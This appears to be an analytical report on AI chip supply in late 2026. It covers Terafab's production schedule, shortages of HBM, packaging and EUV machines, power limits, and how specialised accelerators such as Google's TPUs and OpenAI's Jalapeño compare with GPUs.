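On a call with investors on 20 October 2026, Musk gave his most detailed schedule so far. The research fab in Austin is to produce a working test chip in May or June 2027. The chip will contain SRAM, a simple memory circuit that manufacturers commonly use to refine a new process. Volume production at the main site is to begin in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Musk called these dates very aggressive and said he put "big error bars" on them, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*.

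An analyst on the call asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV lithography machines from ASML. Musk didn't answer directly, but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up their deliveries. Unofficial reports put the arrival of Terafab's first EUV machine in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). If that date is still right, the machine would arrive at about the time the test chip is due. Either the engineers will make the test chip without EUV and learn less from it about the process they need, or the chip will probably be late.

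Sources disagree about whether construction has begun. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) cites Dodge Construction Network data that count the first phase as the largest non-residential project to start in the United States in October. The Russian article *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) describes photographs from late November that show new structures on the site. But the county's construction window, which runs to the end of 2028, opened only on 1 December. Despite its headline, KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reports that officials were still reviewing the permits in December. An application for a concrete plant was also still with the county. These accounts are consistent if early work on the site has started and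 the main buildings still need approval.

Even if construction started in October 2026, the builders would have at most two years to begin production by the third quarter of 2028. Leading-edge logic fabs in the United States can take three years or more. Micron began work on a memory fab in Idaho in late 2022, and Morgan Stanley did not expect it to ship chips until mid-2027. Terafab would have to build its first fab much faster than Micron, which has made memory for decades. Production in 2028 is possible, as Musk said, but a later date is much more likely.

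Meanwhile, Musk's companies are getting chips from other suppliers. They plan to have a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia GPUs running by the middle of 2027, and Samsung has a $16.5 billion agreement to make Tesla's next chip, AI6.

### One complex compared with a network

Terafab would add one location, in a country that already has leading-edge fabs. It would also combine steps that the industry usually carries out in separate plants, often in separate countries. Altman's plan would have put fabs in several regions, at least before the US government objected.

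Terafab is bolder than Altman's plan on ownership. If Musk's companies run the fab, as he has promised, they could become a fourth maker of leading-edge logic chips alongside TSMC, Samsung and Intel, although they would depend on Intel for the manufacturing process. Altman would have had existing foundries run the fabs, so TSMC might have gained an even larger share of the world's advanced chip production.

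Altman's and Musk's plans differ most clearly in who gets the chips. Altman's fabs would have sold to OpenAI and others. Terafab's chips are for Tesla's robots and cars, SpaceX's data centres in space and the models of xAI, Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware adds "the broader AI industry", but it had earlier described the supply as exclusive to Musk's companies, and the governor's announcement mentions only the company's own needs. Other buyers could gain indirectly if Tesla and SpaceX ordered less from TSMC and Samsung. But SpaceX has said it will keep buying much of its hardware elsewhere, so this gain would probably be small for some years.

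## Are AI chips scarce, and which step of production limits them?

AI chips are scarce in late 2026, and the tightest step in production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). How far this supports the case for new fabs depends on what "scarce" means. It can mean that the price stays above the cost of expanding production, so a company could profit by making more. It can also mean rationing, where suppliers have sold out and even customers who would pay the going price have to wait. In the loosest sense, it means only that developers want more compute than they have. That is almost always true, because most developers would use more if it were cheap, so it is a weak reason to build a fab. In his 2024 public call for more fab capacity, Altman claimed scarcity only in this loosest sense.

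A developer can also be short of compute because other companies have it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A larger share of the existing chips would help them as much as new fabs would.

### Packaging was the first limit

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the components used by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips. In late 2024 and early 2025 they took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then expanded, and the four companies' share fell to between 80 and 85 percent. Another Epoch AI estimate puts their share above 90 percent for 2025 as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the remainder includes other designers' chips and errors in the model, so neither figure shows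 that TSMC had idle packaging lines.

Packaging is still in short supply, but the shortage is easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a TrendForce projection that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. Smaller buyers may not have noticed much relief. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, estimates that Nvidia had secured roughly half of the year's projected output.

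Memory became scarcer as the packaging shortage eased. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all the world's HBM, and Epoch AI describes all three HBM manufacturers as effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. If those reports are right, they are better evidence of rationing than buyers' complaints, because customers wouldn't offer to finance a supplier's factory if they could simply place an order.

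### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, and DRAM is also the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. S&P Global (2026) points out that manufacturers make both on the same production lines, so making more HBM means making less ordinary DRAM. The same capacity also produces less memory when it is used for HBM. UDN's *集邦：DRAM供不應求！供應商握HBM定價主導權 估明年合約價倍數上漲* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimates of how much capacity HBM uses and how much memory that capacity produces.

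| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers (year-end) | 18% | 22% | about 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM output in bits | 8% | 9% | about 13% |

The shares for 2027 imply that HBM needs nearly three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives a figure of three to four times.

Ordinary DRAM became expensive before HBM did, because its prices rose every quarter while manufacturers negotiate HBM prices only once a year. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of server memory became worth more than a wafer of HBM, according to TrendForce. Manufacturers could then tell HBM customers that they would earn more by making server memory instead. TrendForce now expects the average price of HBM to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027. Part of that increase comes from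 a shift to HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation, but the price of HBM4 itself would also rise, from $2.05 to between $3 and $5.50, as ITHome's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026) reports.

Memory manufacturers benefit when customers expect higher prices during a negotiation, so price forecasts that draw on industry contacts may be too high. But buyers' behavior also suggests a shortage. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering less memory for its coming Rubin Ultra accelerator, using stacks of eight DRAM chips instead of the planned twelve. The same supply of DRAM chips would then make 50 percent more stacks. The smaller stacks would cost 10 to 20 percent more per gigabit, because every stack needs its own base chip, according to UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026). Nvidia would be unlikely to weaken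 its best product in this way if it could buy enough memory.

TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) puts the shortfall behind these prices at only 1 to 2 percent of DRAM demand in 2026, with a wider gap forecast for 2027. A small shortfall can raise prices sharply when buyers would rather pay double than leave a data centre half-equipped. It could also mean that prices fall quickly once supply exceeds demand.

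Some of the forecasts look too extreme to come true together. In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), TrendForce forecasts that the big cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 50 percent in 2027, and that the share going to memory (including flash storage) will rise from 47 to 68 percent. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for everything else. Spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would therefore fall during the largest building boom the industry has had. More likely, either memory prices will rise less than TrendForce expects or the companies will spend even more.

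### Leading-edge wafers

Processors come from a much larger pool of wafers. The four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, PCs and network equipment took most of the rest. TSMC's advanced fabs were busy, but an AI company could get more wafers by outbidding a phone company, without waiting for a new fab. It could afford to bid high because logic makes up only 13 to 14 percent of an AI chip's component cost, compared with 63 percent for memory, according to Epoch AI. Doubling the wafer price would raise the total component cost by about a seventh.

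This cushion is shrinking as AI accelerators move to the 3 nm process and take up a larger share of its capacity. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that demand for AI chips was still far above what it could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Samsung is the obvious alternative, but its foundry is also running out of capacity, according to *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* (Hsiao, 2026).

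TSMC benefits from being thought indispensable, so its statements are worth checking against its accounts. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 66.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5 percent a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. The margin would be expected to rise if prices had moved further above costs. But when it reached a similar level in the first quarter, TSMC attributed the rise mainly to lower costs, fuller fabs and a favourable exchange rate in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The margin also reflects the cost of existing fabs, and wafers from a new one would cost more. The accounts therefore fit the first meaning of scarcity but don't prove it.

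The company's spending is more persuasive. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) counts 20 new TSMC fabs under construction, 13 of them in Taiwan. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027, and its second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of that year, slightly ahead of schedule, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). But when TSMC raised its sales forecast in October, it did not raise its 2026 budget, and Wei said it was planning prudently for 2027 because consumer markets were weak.

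### EUV machines

New fabs for leading-edge logic and for DRAM compete for the same EUV machines from ASML. ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026. Its expansion plans imply capacity for about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In October 2026 ASML said that even this many machines would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to make more in 2028.

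A shortage of ASML's machines could limit the whole industry, because a new network of fabs would have to join the same queue. The limit may be less strict than it sounds, for two reasons. ASML can raise the output of machines its customers already own, and a model due in early 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. The claim of a shortfall also rests on customers' own forecasts, which can change before delivery, and ASML benefits when chipmakers fear being last in line. Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* cautions that an expression of interest in machines for 2030 is not an order.

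### From gigawatts to wafers

AI companies increasingly measure their planned compute in gigawatts, the electric power that the AI hardware would draw. Converting that figure into wafers shows how much the fabs would have to produce.

Suppose each accelerator accounts for 2 kilowatts. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so it can run 500,000 accelerators. If each accelerator contains two large processor dies (single chips cut from a wafer), that makes a million dies. With 42 good dies per wafer:

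$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{2\ \text{kW per accelerator}} \times \frac{2\ \text{dies per accelerator}}{42\ \text{good dies per wafer}} \approx 23{,}800\ \text{wafers}$$

The dies per accelerator and the good dies per wafer are assumptions, chosen to resemble a large current GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives some support for the 2 kilowatts. It reports that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips when the rest of the server, the network and the cooling are included. So 2 kilowatts corresponds to an accelerator rated at 1 kilowatt.

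Epoch AI's wafer estimates offer a rough check on the conversion of 23,800 wafers per gigawatt. The four designers used about 12 percent of the 3.2 million to 3.5 million leading-edge wafers that went into chips made in 2025, or 384,000 to 420,000 wafers. At that rate, this is enough for 16 to 18 gigawatts. Musk put the world's yearly output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts when he presented Terafab, according to New Atlas' *Elon Musk's next moonshot*, which suggests that the conversion is roughly the right size.

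### Why a logic fab alone may add nothing

The same method can be applied to packaging and memory, and it shows how uneven the supply is. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of world supply for 2025 to show how many gigawatts each component could have supported if AI chips had used all of it. The calculation assumes that every accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, like Nvidia's B300, that the HBM costs $1.67 per gigabit (the average for 2026), and that one CoWoS wafer yields 15 accelerators.

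| Component | World supply, 2025 | Needed per gigawatt | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | 23,800 wafers | 134 to 147 GW |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | 33,300 wafers | 17 to 19 GW |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | $1.9 billion | 16 GW |

An accelerator needs all three components, so the smallest number sets the limit. If a new fab had added 10 percent to the world's logic wafers in 2025, the logic row would have risen by about 14 gigawatts, but the output of working accelerators would have stayed at about 16 gigawatts. The extra wafers would have gone into phones and PCs, or into processors held until memory became available. The accelerators made in 2025 varied a good deal, so the figures are inexact, but no reasonable change in the assumptions would close the gap between the logic row and the other two.

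A new logic fab could even worsen the shortage for a time. Memory manufacturers accounted for 46 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, so supplying the new fab with EUV machines may delay deliveries to memory fabs.

This objection applies now, but a fab takes years to build. Epoch AI expects leading-edge logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. A company that starts building a logic fab now is betting that memory and packaging will have caught up by the time the fab opens.

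### Terafab and the terawatt

Terafab's planners seem to have reached the same conclusion about memory. The project has informally told equipment makers that it wants to reach a million wafers a month after 2032, with about 700,000 for memory and more than 300,000 for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. The memory lines alone would rival Samsung's estimated total DRAM capacity. But while Terafab has Intel as a partner for logic, it has not named a partner or manufacturing process for memory.

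At 300,000 logic wafers a month, Terafab would make 3.6 million a year, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the world's leading-edge supply in 2025. At 23,800 wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 150 gigawatts of compute a year, the middle of the 100 to 200 gigawatts that Musk wants for use on Earth. The terawatt he eventually wants would take about 2 million logic wafers a month, more than the roughly 1.5 million a month that TSMC shipped across all its processes in the third quarter of 2026.

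Better yield alone can't bring Terafab to a terawatt. A standard wafer has room for roughly 65 dies of this size, so 42 good ones corresponds to a yield of about 65 percent. With a perfect yield, Terafab would reach about 234 gigawatts, and each die would still have to account for more than four times as much electricity as in the example to reach a terawatt. Designers are making accelerators that draw more power, which may provide part of that increase. But higher power draw adds gigawatts without necessarily adding computing, while a more efficient chip can do the same computing with fewer gigawatts. If Musk's terawatt counts only the rated power of the chips, not cooling and other overheads, the same wafers supply just 75 gigawatts. Either the plan needs more wafers, or the terawatt has to be a total built up over six or seven years.

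EUV machines are another obstacle. Assuming that a wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and that a machine runs at 70 percent of its rated 230 wafers an hour, 300,000 wafers a month would require about 52 machines, and a terawatt a year would require more than 340. ASML plans a total of 260 for all its customers from 2026 through 2028, and Terafab's memory lines would need machines too.

### Electric power

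Chips relieve a shortage only if data centres have the power to run them. If data centres can add only 10 gigawatts of capacity in a year and manufacturers make enough chips for 16, the chips for the other 6 gigawatts sit in storage. In October 2025, Altman described energy as the binding constraint.

TSMC's managers disagreed three months later. When asked whether electricity would hold back AI, they said that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. They were more worried about Taiwan's electricity supply. TSMC was speaking for its customers, and it had an interest in assuring investors that those customers could use everything they ordered. Its answer also seems to conflict with the evidence that memory was the tighter limit.

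Counts of idle chips would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have them. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. The gap of 4 million follows from Epoch AI's assumption that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, so it isn't evidence that chips are waiting for electricity.

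The buyers' behaviour suggests that chips limited the industry as a whole more than power did in 2026. A cloud company that couldn't power the accelerators it already had would have little reason to pay twice as much for HBM or to finance SK Hynix's expansion. Individual sites may still lack power, and some companies may be buying chips early in case supply gets worse.

At Terafab's planned scale, power would be much harder to find. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) equates 10 gigawatts with roughly twice New York City's power consumption. By that comparison, 150 gigawatts of new compute would need as much electricity as about 30 New York Cities, and the fab would add another 150 gigawatts the next year. This is one reason Musk wants to put so many of the chips in space, where they could run on sunlight.

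### How long could the shortage last?

Packaging is the best precedent for a brief shortage. It was the worst bottleneck in early 2025, and TSMC largely caught up with demand within two years. The memory shortage could also ease, since TrendForce expects new DRAM fabs to make a substantial difference from 2028. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by no more than 5 percent a quarter in the second half of 2027, and Counterpoint, another research firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of the year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

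Demand could also weaken before the new fabs open. Some cloud companies are already spending more cash than they bring in. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warns that a slowdown in spending by the biggest buyers would quickly hurt chipmakers, whether it happened because financing became more expensive or AI companies slowed the development of new models. More efficient models could also reduce demand, since each answer would need less computing. But cheaper answers attract more use, and so far demand for chips has kept growing as models have become more efficient.

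Those who expect a long shortage can point to the largest buyers of ASML's chipmaking machines, who expect demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028. Their long-term contracts with their own customers give that forecast some support. Memory manufacturers have signed similar contracts. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, reports that long-term agreements are tying up a growing share of DRAM capacity, which would leave new buyers short of memory even if total supply improved. Accelerators also need more memory with each generation. Nvidia's H200 had 141 gigabytes of HBM and the B300 has 288, and Nvidia originally planned 384 for Rubin Ultra.

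A shortage through 2027 is therefore likely, at least in memory, and one through 2028 is plausible. Forecasts beyond that are of little use, since even estimates for the current year can change sharply. In May 2026, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised its estimate of memory sales for that year by 61 percent, from $552 billion to $889 billion. A leading-edge fab begun in early 2027 would probably not produce in volume until 2030, so its investors have to judge a market later than any these forecasts cover.

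## How much more computing do specialised chips get from the same factories?

A specialised accelerator is an AI chip designed for a narrower range of work than a GPU, such as only running trained models. If such a chip gets more computing out of each wafer, it increases the supply of computing without a new fab. Google's first chip of this kind did about 15 times as much work as a GPU of its day. GPU designers have since adopted many of the same ideas, and OpenAI reports that its Jalapeño chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work as a recent GPU for the same electric power. The gain for the same amount of scarce memory is probably much smaller.

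Fabs and chip designs contribute to the supply of computing through a simple product:

$$\text{useful compute} = \text{wafers} \times \frac{\text{good chips}}{\text{wafer}} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{chip}} \times \text{share of time in use}$$

"Operations per chip" is the number of operations a chip could do each second if its circuits were never idle, and the last factor is the share of time they spend on useful work. Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the result, so doubling the operations per chip adds as much computing as doubling the number of wafers. But the factors affect each other. A bigger chip does more operations, but fewer fit on a wafer, so a fair comparison has to account for silicon area.

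### Where the gain comes from

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip that Google built almost entirely for this task. The chip has a central grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, each of which holds one weight while the inputs move across the grid. Each multiplier multiplies an input by its weight, adds the result to a running sum and passes the input and the sum on to its neighbours. An input fetched once from the chip's memory is therefore used in up to 256 multiplications. This design, called a systolic array, saves a lot of energy because reading from a large on-chip memory takes much more power than the arithmetic.

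Specialised chips can also save energy and chip area by using shorter numbers. The first TPU used 8-bit integers, while GPUs of the time used longer floating-point numbers. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an addition can take as little as a thirty-eighth of the area. Rounding the weights loses some accuracy, but the result is usually good enough for inference.

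General-purpose processors devote a lot of circuitry to guessing which instruction comes next and reordering the work. A neural network's calculations are known in advance, so Google left out nearly all of that circuitry, and control circuitry took up only 2 percent of the TPU. For the same reason, software could decide what to keep in the on-chip memory, which was 3.5 times as large as the GPU's.

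Google started its TPU chip project in 2013, when it projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. The chip was running 15 months later. On Google's own mix of tasks, one TPU die did 15.3 times as much work as one die of Nvidia's K80 GPU. Both were made on 28 nm processes, so the gain did not come from a newer manufacturing process. The TPU die was also smaller, at no more than 331 square millimetres against 561, so it did at least about 26 times as much work per area of silicon. But Google was testing its own chip, and the K80 was poorly suited to inference with strict limits on response time.

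*AI Chips*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave even larger figures. It put AI chips at tens to thousands of times the efficiency of ordinary central processors, and equated a thousandfold gain with 26 years of progress from smaller transistors. But CSET counts GPUs as AI chips, and data centres that run AI on GPUs already have most of this gain. The useful comparison now is therefore between specialised chips and GPUs that Nvidia has adapted for AI.

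### Google's TPU against current GPUs

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has nearly the same specifications as Nvidia's B200. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives each chip about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 192 gigabytes of HBM. According to xpu.pub, Ironwood needs about as much power as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* infers from a photograph that Ironwood has two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM.

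*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, gave the first outside measurements of the Ironwood TPU. The tests ran Qwen3.5, a large open model, and counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens a second per chip, 5 percent more than the B200 GPU's 8,903. At most of the faster response speeds, the TPU was no better than the GPUs, or worse.

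Yet at the same setting Ironwood delivered 50 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200. Since it did only 5 percent more work per chip, it must cost about 30 percent less per hour. Nearly all of the advantage per dollar comes from this lower price, which Ibarra and colleagues estimated with their own cost model. The lower price is a good reason to buy TPUs, but it doesn't increase the amount of computing a fab can produce.

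Nvidia's chips can also use 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't, and are still ahead when a customer accepts the small loss of quality. Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, closes that gap. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google claims the chip has about 80 percent better performance per dollar than Ironwood and twice the performance per watt. Those claims compare one TPU with another, so they don't show how far the new chip is ahead of a GPU.

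### OpenAI's results for Jalapeño

OpenAI published the first measurements of Jalapeño, its inference chip, in August 2026. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) uses InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how fast a system serves requests to a model. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000.

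OpenAI tested Jalapeño on three open models: its own GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. It compared the GPT-OSS results with those for Nvidia's GB200 system, and the other two with those for the newer GB300. It then divided the tokens processed per second by each accelerator's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The fourth column below shows the comparison without that division.

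| Model and rival | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Gain per kilowatt | Jalapeño's output per accelerator, relative to its rival | Time to complete a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 | 1.9 times | 111% | 1.03 s vs 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 | 1.7 times | 83% | 1.65 s vs 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 | 1.5 times | 77% | 1.56 s vs 5.31 s |

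A GB300 accelerator still does more work than Jalapeño on the two larger models. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead at 20 to 25 percent; by OpenAI's figures, it is 20 percent on DeepSeek R1 and 30 percent on Kimi.

OpenAI also reports a gain of 104 times on DeepSeek R1, but this applies at the GB300's fastest response speed for a single user, where its throughput had fallen to 1 percent of its peak. The figure matters to someone who wants very fast answers, but the peak figures in the table are more relevant to the total amount of computing that a supply of chips can provide.

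OpenAI ran these tests itself and, according to Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, supplied all the numbers. The three watched the InferenceX runs in its laboratory, and I consider them credible witnesses. They also confirmed that the models scored about as well on a set of mathematics problems as on Nvidia chips, so OpenAI hadn't gained speed by making the answers worse. But they didn't run the full suite, and they had seen no results for long sessions with AI agents, which put more strain on memory and software.

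Blackwell is also an older chip. Shan and colleagues think the fair comparison is with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which was starting to ship when OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Using the best public figures for Rubin, from July, they found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar. Both systems were at an early stage and will improve before OpenAI has Jalapeño in large numbers. Jalapeño production is due to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output late in the year.

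### What the results mean for wafers and memory

A GB300 accelerator contains two large compute dies, while Jalapeño has only one. Per compute die, Jalapeño therefore did 1.5 to 1.7 times as much work as the GB300 on the two larger models. But TSMC makes Jalapeño's die on a 3 nm process and the GB300's on a 4 nm one, so some of this gain comes from the manufacturing process rather than from specialisation.

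Rubin is a cleaner comparison because its compute dies are about the same size as Jalapeño's and are made with the same TSMC process. According to Shan and colleagues, a revised Jalapeño can do 13.4 thousand trillion 4-bit operations a second, and a single Rubin die can do 17.5 thousand trillion. The GPU gets about 30 percent more peak operations from the same amount of silicon, though it also draws more power. Jalapeño can therefore do more useful work per die than Rubin only if it is in use for a larger share of the time.

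OpenAI's designers concentrated on that factor. They divided the processor cores and the HBM into slices and gave each group of cores fast access to its own slice. The weights and the stored record of the conversation so far can stay in these memory slices, and a separate network combines the results. As a result, the multipliers spend less time waiting for data. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes a systolic array of the same broad family as Google's.

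HBM was the tightest bottleneck in production in 2026, so work per memory stack may matter more than work per wafer. Jalapeño reads 15.4 terabytes a second from memory that runs at about 10 gigabits a second per pin. A standard HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, which implies that Jalapeño has six stacks. The GB300 has eight stacks of an older type. By this count, Jalapeño does about 11 percent more work per stack than the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and only 2 percent more on Kimi. The estimate is rough, since stacks differ in how many memory chips they contain, but it suggests that OpenAI would get hardly any more computing from the same supply of HBM by putting it in Jalapeños instead of GB300s.

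OpenAI may be content with that. Shan and colleagues say that the company's constraint is electric power at its data centres, and Jalapeño saves power.

AI tools can save some silicon too. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the circuit area of Jalapeño's vector unit by 13 percent and its matrix unit by 10 percent. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these savings apply to individual blocks, not the whole chip. In Google's first TPU, the matrix unit took up a quarter of the die, so making it 10 percent smaller would have saved 2.5 percent of the die. AMD has used OpenAI's models to make similar improvements to parts of its next GPU, so the technique doesn't favour specialised chips.

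### From one chip to a whole fleet

A company that buys inference chips still has other work to do. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole. If a new chip is $s$ times better on a share $p$ of the work, the overall gain is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a specialised chip is five times faster on 70 percent of a fleet's work. A job that took 100 hours now takes 44, with 30 for the unchanged part and 14 for the rest, so the fleet does about 2.3 times as much work. Even an infinitely fast chip could not raise this above 3.3 times, because the unchanged part would still take 30 hours.

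If the gain on the same 70 percent is Jalapeño's measured 1.5 to 1.9 times instead of five, the overall gain in work per unit of power is 1.3 to 1.5 times. The 70 percent share is only an example, but some work would see no gain, since Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that this leaves OpenAI highly dependent on Nvidia and others.

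Dividing a fleet can also leave chips idle. Suppose an operator reserves half of its accelerators for reading prompts and half for writing answers, but 70 percent of the work in today's requests is reading prompts. The prompt half is then fully occupied when the fleet reaches only 71 percent of its total capacity, and the other half is idle more than half the time. OpenAI avoided this by using the same Jalapeño chips for both stages. A fleet split between training and inference faces a similar problem when the balance of work changes.

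### Four limits on specialisation

**Memory bandwidth.** A multiplier can't work on numbers that haven't arrived. A chip's speed is at most the smaller of two figures, its peak speed and

$$\text{bytes read per second} \times \text{operations per byte}$$

Google's first TPU had a peak of 92 trillion operations a second but could read only 34 billion bytes a second from its main memory. One of the networks that Jouppi and colleagues tested did 128 operations for each byte of weights, counting multiplication and addition separately. At that ratio, memory could supply weights fast enough for only 4.4 trillion operations a second, less than 5 percent of the peak, and the chip reached 3.7 trillion. Memory bandwidth limited performance on four of the six networks tested. In the team's model of the chip, quadrupling the bandwidth tripled average performance, while quadrupling the clock speed had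 little effect.

The same problem arises when a language model generates text. The system has to reread the model's weights from HBM for each new token, and most of the multipliers sit idle in the meantime. One read can serve many users, but then each user waits longer. OpenAI addressed this by buying faster HBM, so part of Jalapeño's advantage depends on more advanced versions of the scarcest component.

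A specialised chip can become a poorer fit as AI models change. The array in Google's Ironwood chip is 256 multipliers wide, but GPT-OSS, which OpenAI designed without Google's chips in mind, does part of its work on tables only 64 numbers wide. Those steps can use at most a quarter of the array, while Nvidia's smaller multiplier units lose almost nothing. Google has also changed its choice of dedicated circuitry. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that the TPU 8i replaces a block Google had used since its fourth-generation TPU with a new one.

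This problem dates back to at least 2016, when most researchers designing AI chips were optimising them for image-recognition networks, which made up only 5 percent of the TPU's work at Google. OpenAI's answer is to specialise less. Shan and colleagues describe its Jalapeño chip as a general inference chip that copes with awkward table sizes, and dispute the common view that it is tailored to OpenAI's models. A more general chip is less likely to become obsolete when models change, but it gives up some of what a narrower design might gain today.

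**Software.** Each new family of models needs kernels, small programs that carry out the main calculations on a particular chip. Some kernels for Jalapeño are about 3,000 lines long. Google's engineers and their partners spent hundreds of hours preparing the first model for Ironwood's new software. TechInsights considers immature software a weak point of Jalapeño, while Shan and colleagues call it "already proven". Within two months, OpenAI got good performance from three models it had not planned for, with its coding tool Codex writing much of the code. That supports the optimists, but results from three models on a simple benchmark don't show that the software is ready for a full commercial service. AI will probably weaken this limit before the other three.

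Jalapeño still competes with Rubin for TSMC's 3 nm wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM, and Ironwood also uses HBM and advanced packaging. A company's attempt to design its own accelerator may also fail. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's chip programmes have yet to succeed, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's.

### Does cheaper computing reduce the demand for chips?

If each chip does more, the world could need fewer chips, or it could use so much more AI that it needs more of them. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect. When it more than cancels the saving, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

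Whether more efficient accelerators reduce the number needed depends on how strongly the use of computing responds to price. Suppose that accelerators become twice as efficient and the price of computing halves. People would then need 25 percent fewer accelerators if they used 50 percent more computing, but 50 percent more accelerators if they used three times as much computing.

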